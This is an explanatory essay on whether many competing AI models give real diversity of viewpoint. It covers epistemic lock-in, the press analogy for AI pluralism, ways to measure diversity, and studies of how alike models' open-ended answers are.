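# Does Competition Among AI Models Produce Real Diversity of Viewpoint?

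## The case for many models as a safeguard

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most people meet these models as assistants, such as ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. They use it for homework and computer code, but they also ask it about medicine, history, religion and politics, including many questions on which reasonable people disagree.

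If everybody put those questions to one assistant, its slant and its mistakes would reach everybody. Many people are reassured that there are several assistants and that their makers compete. They hope competition will protect viewpoint pluralism, a state in which people can and do encounter seriously different answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

### How developers make an assistant

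Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict this text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few organisations attempt it.

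Pretraining produces a "base model", which can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. If prompted with "Should sixteen-year-olds have the vote?", it might continue in the style of a campaign leaflet, an angry comment or an exam paper, because its training text contained all of these. The later stages, together called post-training, teach it to answer requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate more highly. Developers often train a second, smaller model to predict these ratings, then use its scores in place of a human judge. Some developers also write down principles and have a model criticise and revise answers to follow them.

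By the end of training, a model might answer the voting question with a verdict, a list of arguments on each side or a polite refusal. People at the company choose the text, write the examples and brief the raters, and any of those choices can change the answer. Pretraining has the deepest effect. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies could misuse these techniques, that a model cannot supply information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the conversation provides it. Post-training changes are shallower, though they persist. The shallowest control is the system prompt, hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation and can rewrite in minutes. Two assistants can therefore share nearly everything they absorbed in pretraining and still sound quite different.

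### What it would mean for a belief to lock in

Epistemic lock-in is a state in which a society's beliefs or values become very hard to revise, even when they are wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of ideas staying dominant while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. Its examples are the belief that the sun goes round the earth and the acceptance of slavery, both of which long predate computers. A belief can be widely held without being locked in. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes cancer, but researchers could still overturn that view if the evidence changed. A locked-in belief is no longer open to this kind of correction, because hardly anyone still knows of an alternative or sees a reason to look for one.

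Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop through which assistants could produce this. The model learns what people believe from their writing and ratings. It repeats those beliefs to users, who treat the answer as coming from an independent third party and grow more confident. Developers then train the next model on what the more confident users write.

The problem is double counting, which a small example in the spirit of their mathematical model can show. Suppose ten users each hold one unit of evidence for a claim, and no new evidence arrives. The assistant adds up their views and reports the claim with ten units of confidence. Each user assumes the assistant has independent evidence, adds its ten units to their own one, and now holds eleven. The assistant adds up the users' views again and reports 110, though the group still has only ten units of evidence. Real users discount what a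 machine tells them, and the effect dies away if they discount it heavily enough. People also check facts, and models can learn from sources other than human opinion. How far these factors offset the double counting is an open question.

A recent hoax shows part of how an error can lock in. Researchers released information about a disease that does not exist, "bixonimania", and chatbots began to describe it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The claim first appeared in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, under the name of an invented researcher. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, human researchers who relied on AI output then repeated the claim in their own work. If nobody had exposed the hoax, later training text could have included papers by real scientists that treated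 the disease as established, and a later model's wrong answer would have had better support. Bixonimania did not lock in because its inventors knew it was false, but with an honest mistake nobody starts out with that knowledge.

### The argument from the press

The loop in the arithmetic above involves only one assistant. If there were several, made by people who disagree with one another, a user who got conflicting answers would have a reason to trust each answer less and look further.

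The best-known advocate of this remedy is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He made the case in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Critics were then accusing Google's Gemini of a political slant, and LeCun replied that no company could build an unbiased system, however good its engineers, because people disagree about what bias is and any assistant will look slanted to some of them. He said liberal democracies had faced the same problem with newspapers and had concluded that "the press needs to be free and diverse". He added that science also advances by people arguing for different opinions until a consensus forms.

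LeCun made the argument at the United Nations that December. According to the UN Security Council's meeting record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he predicted that AI systems would eventually mediate everyone's entire digital diet, and said they must therefore be numerous and diverse enough to represent all cultures and value systems. He repeated the comparison with the press in a 2026 keynote, and Belshaw published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

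Only a few companies can afford pretraining, so LeCun wants them to publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, so that governments, charities and businesses can adapt them to their own values. People often mistake him for a defender of the present market, but he doubts that the large companies will supply the variety themselves, because each sells to a huge public and must avoid offending much of it. His current project, Tapestry, would go further by having partners around the world train one shared model, which each would then adapt. All the diversity in that scheme would have to come from post-training.

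*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful version of the argument. It gives several reasons why no single assistant can be neutral: the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, declining to take a side favours whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. The paper proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality, one of which, "neutrality through diversity", works across all AI systems at once. Many biased systems exist side by side, and users either combine their answers or pick the system that suits them. The idea comes from the "marketplace of ideas", which the paper traces to the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held in 1919 that the best ideas prevail through competition.

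Fisher and colleagues also give the idea a formula:

Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k

Here x is a question, Mᵢ(x) is model i's answer, and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The ecosystem counts as diverse when the variance exceeds some threshold k. The formula doesn't show how the answers are grouped. Suppose ten models' answers to a political question are placed on a numerical scale. If nine models sit at 0 and one sits at 10, the variance is 9. If five sit at −3 and five at +3, the variance is also 9, but most people would call the second market divided and the first nearly unanimous, with one outlier. The formula also leaves out how many people use each model and whether anybody cares about x. Fisher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that an ecosystem of this kind did not yet exist, and that it would need developers to be open about their models' biases, which was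 not common practice.

Ball and Hackemann reach the same conclusion out of concern about power. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or criticising a president. Audits and disclosure would help to reveal such tampering, but knowing that an assistant is censored does little to help a user who has no alternative. They therefore claim that "the variety and plurality of models is a value in itself", although the reasons they give concern its consequences. They argue that plurality keeps market power and political influence from becoming concentrated and that, as in journalism, it is the only way to approach an objectivity that no single source will reach. They call for policies that prevent dependence on any one company or country.

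*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that varied groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Its example is peptic ulcers, which for decades were blamed on either excess stomach acid or bacterial infection. Early studies favoured acid, an influential 1954 paper seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on infection almost stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that bacteria were to blame. A more uniform profession might have lost the right answer. The paper is about teams of AI agents doing research, so applying its argument to assistants that the public consults takes an extra step. The dissenters in the ulcer case also worked in the same field as everyone else, where colleagues could eventually see their results.

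These arguments make a strong case that a varied set of models would help users notice errors, keep unpopular answers in circulation until somebody can test them, and force a censor to control many systems instead of one.

### Four conditions

Having many products on sale doesn't guarantee any of this, because the models must first differ from one another. LeCun told the Security Council that developers had published 85,000 open models derived from Meta's Llama, but that count doesn't show how many would give different answers about, say, the causes of poverty. A company can also take a model that someone else trained and give it a new name and tone of voice.

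The models also have to differ on important questions. Differences in how chatty they are, or in whether they recommend Lisbon or Porto for a holiday, do little to prevent lock-in if they all give the same account of a disputed war or leave out the same school of economic thought.

Users also have to encounter the differences between models. A chat window shows each person one answer, without the rival headlines that a newsstand displays side by side. Fisher and colleagues describe two ways of using a diverse market. Combining answers from several systems would expose people to disagreement, but picking the system that suits them could leave each person hearing one viewpoint even though society as a whole had many. LeCun remarked in the 2026 keynote that people will use the best system around. If so, the alternatives may go mostly unused. How much this matters depends on the danger. An alternative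 that few people use still has value against a censor, because people can switch to it. It does much less against the double-counting loop, which continues through whichever assistant people consult.

Finally, the differences between models have to last under competition. Rivals sometimes set themselves apart and sometimes pursue the same customers, and economists have modeled both. Governments can also make models more alike. Ball and Hackemann describe how a state with a large market can set rules that a company then finds cheapest to apply to all its users. A market with real variety may therefore lose it within a few years, even if no company closes.

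The case for many models depends on all four conditions holding at once, at least to some degree. Strong evidence for one cannot make up for the absence of another.

### The opposite expectation

Many models might also behave much like one. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a worry they credit to Messeri and Crockett, who wrote in 2024 that AI could create "scientific monocultures". People who trust AI more than human judgment may come to favour the questions and methods that suit it, which would narrow the range of ideas under discussion. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown across a whole field, which one disease can destroy. Having several models would offer little protection if they all shared the same strengths and gaps. There is some reason to expect this, because developers draw on much the same internet data for pretraining and use similar methods afterwards. Some also train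 their models to imitate the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Newspapers copy from one another too, but a newspaper can also send its own reporter to gather new information.

The bixonimania episode partly fits this expectation. *Quo Vadis?* lists Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT among the systems that repeated the invented disease, so a user who checked one of these products against another could have become more convinced the disease was real. But almost nothing on the internet contradicted the hoax, because nobody had reason to write about a disease that did not exist. Training text on immigration or abortion contains many conflicting views, which gives rival developers far more material for building different assistants, if they choose to.

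## Which kinds of difference count

Developers who used that material could build assistants that differ in many ways, but most of those differences would do nothing to prevent lock-in. An assessor therefore has to decide which differences matter before comparing models.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on models that reflect human disagreement, uses the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. If someone asked five assistants that question, their answers could differ in at least six ways.

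### Six ways for answers to differ

The most visible difference is in wording and layout. One assistant produces a bulleted list under bold headings and another produces two plain paragraphs. This neither adds to nor reduces viewpoint pluralism, but readers may wrongly conclude that answers that look very different contain different views. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had annotators rate how alike pairs of AI answers were. Meaning counted for most, but the form of the answers still affected the ratings after the researchers controlled for meaning.

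Answers can also differ in the ideas they offer. One might cover delivery vans and shop takings, while another covers ambulances and wheelchair users. Either list could serve its reader well, so the harm from sameness only appears across many readers. If every assistant leaves out wheelchair users, a whole council could debate the plan without anyone mentioning them. Sameness is a loss wherever a question has many good answers, though a small one if people have plenty of other sources of ideas.

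With factual claims, agreement is good when the shared claim is true and very bad when it is false. Comparing the models' answers doesn't show which is the case, as with anyone who checked one chatbot's account of bixonimania against another's. An assessor needs an answer key that doesn't come from the models, because their agreement is only good evidence if they tend to make different mistakes. Rewarding difference for its own sake makes no sense here, since an assistant that gives the wrong dose of a drug adds nothing useful when four others give the right one.

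Most people expect variety in opinions. Reasonable people disagree about car-free streets, so five identical recommendations would be a warning sign, but not proof of a problem. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow range of answers is appropriate when the people concerned mostly agree.

A model's opinions rest on its values, meaning the weight its answers give to things like liberty, safety and fairness. Two assistants might both favour closing the streets to cars, one for clean air and the other for children's safety, and then disagree about a plan to allow electric cars back in. Models with the same values can also disagree because they start from different facts. Some shared values, such as honesty, are welcome, but a shared ranking of liberty against equality is more worrying than any single shared opinion because it would skew the answers to thousands of questions nobody has asked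 yet.

Finally, models differ in what they refuse to discuss. No assistant needs to explain how to make nerve gas, but if every assistant refused to discuss a particular massacre, users couldn't learn about it from any of them. Refusals are hard to count because they aren't viewpoints but aren't neutral either.

### Settled and open questions

Agreement is welcome on settled questions and suspect on open ones, so a lot depends on how the assessor sorts them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as "correct" if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept it. An answer is "reasonable" if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population does. The paper uses "Overton window" for the set of all reasonable answers, borrowing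 political scientists' term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable.

Each definition has one clause about evidence and another about how many people agree. The second clause is a problem for anyone worried about lock-in, because widespread agreement is a symptom of a locked-in belief. When nearly everybody believed that the sun went round the earth, that claim would have counted as correct, and an assessor would have welcomed models that all agreed on it.

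On factual questions the assessor can avoid this by using the evidence clause alone. Moral questions are harder because there is usually nothing to verify. Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and few people would want an assistant to argue for it for balance. But societies that accepted slavery would also have considered the question settled. No rule reliably separates settled moral questions from open ones. The best an assessor can do is publish the list of questions, with the reason for treating each one as settled or open, so that others can dispute it.

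### Mill's case for dissent, and its limits

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons for letting people hear opinions that most of them reject. The unpopular opinion may be true. It may be partly true and supply something the prevailing view lacks. Even if the prevailing view is the whole truth, people who never hear a challenge to it will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the grounds for it. Over time they will also forget what it means, until it becomes one of what Mill called "dead beliefs".

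The last two reasons apply even when everyone is already right, so on Mill's view agreement has a drawback even on settled questions. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, and he still thought this a good thing, but he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the opponents who had disappeared.

Variety is not good in itself. If one assistant began to deny that smoking causes cancer, the number of viewpoints would rise, and some smokers would believe the false claim. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one. They suggest that models state how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models did this badly. Stirling (2007) argues more generally, in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, that diversity rarely comes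 without a drawback, because diversifying means making room for options that one would otherwise rate lower.

Mill also imagined false opinions being voiced in an argument, where someone would answer them. A person who asks one assistant about a rash and gets an eccentric diagnosis hears nobody dispute it. Mill's reasons therefore support having models that disagree where users can compare their answers, but give much less support to tolerating an error that reaches one person unopposed.

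### Within one source or across several

Mill's view of debate gives reason to doubt that a single assistant could supply the dissent by itself. He thought people should hear objections from those who actually believe them, because a teacher who rejects an argument tends to present it weakly.

European media policy has long dealt with the same choice. It distinguishes internal pluralism, a range of views within one outlet, such as a broadcaster that must give rival parties a fair hearing, from external pluralism, a range of views across outlets, each free to be partisan. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, traces internal pluralism to public broadcasting and says external pluralism followed once governments had opened the market and begun to worry about a few owners controlling it.

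In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered how balance within one broadcaster relates to diversity across broadcasters, or external pluralism. Moldova had revoked a television channel's licence after the channel repeatedly favoured one party in its news bulletins and gave the people it attacked no chance to reply. The Court said that strong external pluralism can make up for a lack of balance at one broadcaster, but that having several channels is not enough, because the programmes overall must be diverse. It accepted that Moldova could demand balance from every channel, even though four other broadcasters had national coverage. Frequencies were scarce at the time, which helped the state's case. AI models face no such limit, although cost keeps the number of developers small.

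Regulators have since added a third dimension, exposure, meaning what people see. IViR's *Media pluralism*, a teaching guide from the University of Amsterdam, describes the traditional assumption that many sources will lead to varied content, and varied content to varied exposure, but either step can fail on its own.

If every AI assistant set out the whole range of reasonable views fairly, they would all give much the same answer. A test of similarity between models would then indicate a monoculture, even though every user would meet several viewpoints. Similar answers are therefore a bad sign only if each one is also narrow. External pluralism, meaning differences between assistants, would still be useful in case all the balanced answers left out the same view.

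### Three forms of pluralism in a single model

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which one model can be pluralistic. Under Overton pluralism, which is another name for internal pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers. For example, it might set out the case for expanding car-free streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things as they are.

A steerable model instead adopts a perspective when the user asks for one. For example, if a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons consistently from that priority. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "rural voter" can produce a stereotype. The bigger problem for lock-in is that people can't request a viewpoint they have never heard of.

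Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as some population does. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then so should the model's answers over many conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey. As protection against lock-in it is weak, because each user sees only one answer, and a mistaken majority gets its mistake repeated in proportion.

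The choice of group to match is also disputed. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is unclear whether the model should match the whole world, a local community or a panel of experts, and that existing opinion reflects existing inequalities and shifts over time. A good overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences gets both badly wrong but still matches the overall figure of 50%.

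Research on these forms is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies, up to October 2026, that stated a pluralistic aim and named a real human population to measure it against. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, the form that does most to show an individual user the alternatives.

### Counting viewpoints

After choosing a kind of difference, an assessor still has to work out how much of it a market contains. Stirling breaks diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly things are spread across them, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. Stirling judges twenty kinds of beetle less diverse than a smaller set of species that includes reptiles and mammals, because the beetles have more variety but less disparity. Balance matters too, since an electricity system that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources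 may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three similar sources.

The effective number combines variety and balance. It is the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the unequal mixture actually observed. If pᵢ is the share of viewpoint i, one version is

1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two answers picked at random express the same viewpoint. Suppose 70% of answers about car-free streets favour broad expansion, while expansion with exemptions, no change and letting cars back in get 10% each. The sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1 / 0.52 is about 1.9. The market offers four viewpoints but is about as diverse as one with two equally common viewpoints.

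Another version uses the Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how unpredictable a random pick is:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For the same shares, this measure is about 2.6 because it gives rare viewpoints more weight. The 1.9 figure is more useful for assessing what most people hear, while 2.6 and the plain count of four are more useful for assessing whether minority views survive.

In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost urges ecologists to convert raw diversity indices to effective numbers, because the raw indices can mislead where effective numbers do not. If a hundred equally common viewpoints shrink to ten, the popular index 1 − Σ pᵢ² falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, while the effective number falls from 100 to 10.

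Both formulas still ignore disparity. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that standard ecological measures rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. Their solution adds a similarity score zᵢⱼ for each pair of types, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical:

1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ

The sum now covers every pair of types, including each type paired with itself, and equals the average similarity of two randomly chosen answers. If broad expansion and expansion with exemptions are half alike (z = 0.5) and all other pairs of different types have nothing in common, the sum rises to 0.59 and the effective number drops from 1.9 to 1.7.

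This also guards against a simple way to inflate the count. Suppose an assessor counts two phrasings of the case for broad expansion as two viewpoints, with 35% each. The plain formula then gives 3.6 instead of 1.9, even though there is no new viewpoint. Setting z = 1 between the two phrasings brings the result back to 1.9.

The effective number also distinguishes the two markets that Fisher and colleagues' variance formula could not tell apart. It is 1.2 when nine models are in one place and one is far away, and 2.0 when the models are split evenly between two places.

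### What to check

Before collecting any answers, an assessor should write down which kind of difference is being measured, which questions count as open, what the possible viewpoints are and how similar each pair is. Choosing the categories afterwards makes it easy to get whatever number the assessor hoped for. The results should include both the effective number of viewpoints and the share held by the most common one, and should report a single model's balanced answers separately from disagreement between models.

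In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show how much the effective number can depend on which responses are counted. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The effective number, calculated from the entropy, was 6.23. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors, and these supplied most of the rare ones. When these responses were excluded, the effective number fell by more than two-thirds, to 1.86, while the share of responses containing a river, the most common answer, rose only from 80.5% to 85.1%.

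## Comparing models' open-ended answers by similarity of meaning

Sorting metaphors by what they compare time to works for one prompt, but someone has to choose new categories for each question. Researchers with tens of thousands of answers usually use embedding similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning. The best-known evidence that rival models answer alike uses this score, and much of the dispute over that evidence is about what a high score means.

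### How the score works

An embedding model is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. A popular one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers whether the text is a word or a short paragraph. The numbers have no individual meaning but together describe the direction of an arrow. Developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get arrows pointing in nearly the same direction.

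The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. Suppose an embedding model produced only two numbers per text, and three answers were (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. The first and second answers score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so their arrows point in almost the same direction. The first and third score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which means no similarity on this measure. Some researchers instead report distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so a similarity of 0.96 is a distance of 0.04. To compare two models, a researcher asks both the same questions, scores each pair of answers and averages the scores.

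Similarity scores from different embedding models are not interchangeable. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each of their 15 models repeated itself, the same answers had an average similarity score of 0.805 with OpenAI's embedding model and 0.831 with Google's.

A bigger problem is that developers build embedding models mainly to search for texts on the same topic, and two answers to the same question already share a topic. Qiu and colleagues had annotators rate pairs of AI answers for similarity of meaning. In one example, a pair had an embedding similarity score of 0.852, but the annotators rated it only 3 out of 5. Across 90 pairs, the correlation between the embedding scores and the annotators' ratings was 0.417, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. The correlation was 0.606 when the researchers used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence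 by sentence.

Similarity scores can miss disagreement, which matters a lot when comparing viewpoints. An essay in favour of car-free streets and an essay against them will both discuss shops, buses and residents, so they can score as similar while recommending opposite things.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind*. They built a dataset, Infinity-Chat, by extracting 26,070 questions that have many good answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the main test they chose 100 questions, such as requests for a motto, a joke or a tip for managing a team. A majority of three human judges agreed that the question was open-ended for 89% of these.

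They then put the 100 questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different questions. Rewording the question made little difference. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.821 for answers to the same wording and 0.781 for answers to a paraphrase.

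Between-model similarity was nearly as high, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models produced identical mottos, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is little evidence of similarity between rival companies' models. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about eight different models on average.

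In their most famous example, they plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. They reported just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They called the overall pattern the Artificial Hivemind and warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

The questions in Infinity-Chat limit what the study can show about lock-in. Jiang and colleagues classed 58% of them as requests for creative content, but only 2.3% as value-laden and 2.5% as controversial. Most of the evidence therefore concerns creative tasks such as writing slogans and stories, where similar answers mean fewer ideas. The study provides little evidence on whether models agree about abortion or immigration.

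### Were there really two clusters?

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues critically re-examined the study by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang's group shared the answers from 43 of the models it had tested, and Schaeffer's group collected 9,000 new answers by asking 15 mostly newer models for metaphors on twelve topics, including time.

Schaeffer and colleagues first criticized the plot, which Jiang and colleagues had drawn by compressing each long vector into two numbers. This discards information, and in the new data the same compression kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked for clusters with less compression, they found between 4 and 52 per topic, depending on the method. That range is too wide to put much trust in any single count. Some deliberately coarse settings did give two clusters on the original answers, but the standard settings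 never did.

Their count of what each answer compared time to is more convincing. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of their own answers and 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the original study. Weaving, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but because one metaphor is so dominant, correcting the description hardly makes the answers look more varied.

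Time was also one of the most repetitive of the twelve topics. It ranked first for repetition within models and third when the critics pooled all the models' answers, so a reader who knows the study only from the river example will probably overestimate how uniform the models are.

### A stricter baseline

The more important objection concerns the baseline, the similarity to expect if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions, and only about 1 in 2,000 of the mismatched pairs scored as high as 0.8. Answers to different questions, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen levels, would have little in common whoever wrote them. Any two people who answered the same question and stayed on topic would also score above this baseline.

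Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by clustering the vectors and, separately, by having a model label the idea in each answer. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high can't show that two answers contain the same idea.

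Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is about twice the 32% found by clustering and three times the 20% found by labelling. However, the 61.2% comes from their test of models repeating themselves, so it is better evidence of repetition within a model than of agreement between rivals. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what two different ideas would score. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different models and questions, but it suggests that some pairs of rivals are much less alike than their raw scores make them look.

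The stricter baseline is biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people share ideas too. A group of human writers would probably also use the river metaphor fairly often, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. People's answers must therefore be somewhat more similar than this baseline suggests, but nobody knows by how much, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to their questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most came from AI and did not use them as a baseline.

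The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same problem. It would be one if each model's answers were completely distinct from the others', and about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 truly different writers.

None of this shows that models are diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim model responses are diverse". The newer models they tested repeated themselves about as much as the original ones. They conclude only that the published evidence does not establish that a hivemind exists.

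### Asking for variety

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a way of choosing each next word that its inventors promoted as increasing variety. Most of the repetition remained, so they concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one technique's failure is not evidence that others would fail, and that no one had shown that min-p increases variety.

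Each of five reworded prompts produced more varied answers than the plain request in at least 79% of comparisons. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another told the model to avoid whatever most language models would say. The most effective prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

The improvement is real but limited. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. Nobody checked the quality of the new metaphors. Most of the gain came from each model varying its own answers more. The differences between models grew less, and on one of the three measures they did not grow at all. Better prompts may therefore help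 a person get more varied answers from one assistant without giving them much more reason to consult a second.

### Models against people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people, which the hivemind study does not, but it uses different tasks from that study. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. A version of their study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

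The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, an article about the research, gives the example of using a book as a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling. In Forward Flow, a person starts from a given word and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. These short, fixed formats help keep differences in writing style out of the scores.

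For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used seven models from seven developers, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. They measured the average distance between one model's answers and another's, and between one person's answers and another's.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
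| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every test, the models' answers were closer to one another in meaning than people's answers were. A typical model's answers scored about as high for originality as a typical person's, so poorer performance does not explain the similarity. A user judging one answer at a time could not notice it.

Some of the gap may come from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers to the Alternate Uses Task, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half as large as on the full task. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising them a $200 reward, raised their distance on the full task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

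To check whether some participants might have used AI, the researchers also looked at data from earlier studies, collected in person before chatbots became common. Those data showed broadly similar variety among people.

They also compared five models from Meta's Llama family with models from different companies. The average distances were almost the same, 0.441 and 0.445, so choosing models from different companies added almost no diversity on this task. The comparison tested only one family, Llama, on one task, and the models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for today's models or for political questions.

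The comparison with humans makes the case for homogeneity considerably stronger than the hivemind figures do alone. However, the task was to think of uses for objects such as forks and hammers. People draw on their experience of different kitchens, jobs and childhoods for that task, and it is unclear how much those differences would matter for a question about the causes of inflation.

### Are models growing more alike?

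Those studies each describe models at one moment. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They collected one answer from every model for each of ten objects from the Alternate Uses Task and each of the 100 questions from Infinity-Chat.

To measure change over time, they sorted the models into nine groups by release date and compared only models from different providers within the same group. They fitted a straight line to the distances. Because some providers release many more models than others, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, picking one model per provider in each group. The line sloped downward in every repetition, on both sets of questions.

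The average distance between providers fell much more on the Alternate Uses Task, from about 0.50 to below 0.40, than on Infinity-Chat, where it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Infinity-Chat's questions are closer to what people ask models, and a change of that size over three years would be hard for any user to notice.

Wenger and Kenett used the same embedding model, and their human participants averaged 0.738 on the Alternate Uses Task. If the two studies are comparable, the newest models have moved further from human variety on this test. But the studies used different objects, and Patel and colleagues did not hold the length of the answers constant. Length can matter, because the distance between models was slightly lower when Wenger and Kenett used a prompt that drew longer answers from them.

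It is also somewhat uncertain whether the trend reflects a change in models' ideas or only in the score. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and found that the embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues. When they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Models may be discussing the same general topics more often while making more varied points about them. Fifteen fairly small models can't settle this, but the disagreement between the two measures is a good reason not to treat the downward trend as established.

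### Choosing a fair baseline

An average similarity of 0.8 tells an assessor very little without a comparison, and the right comparison depends on the worry.

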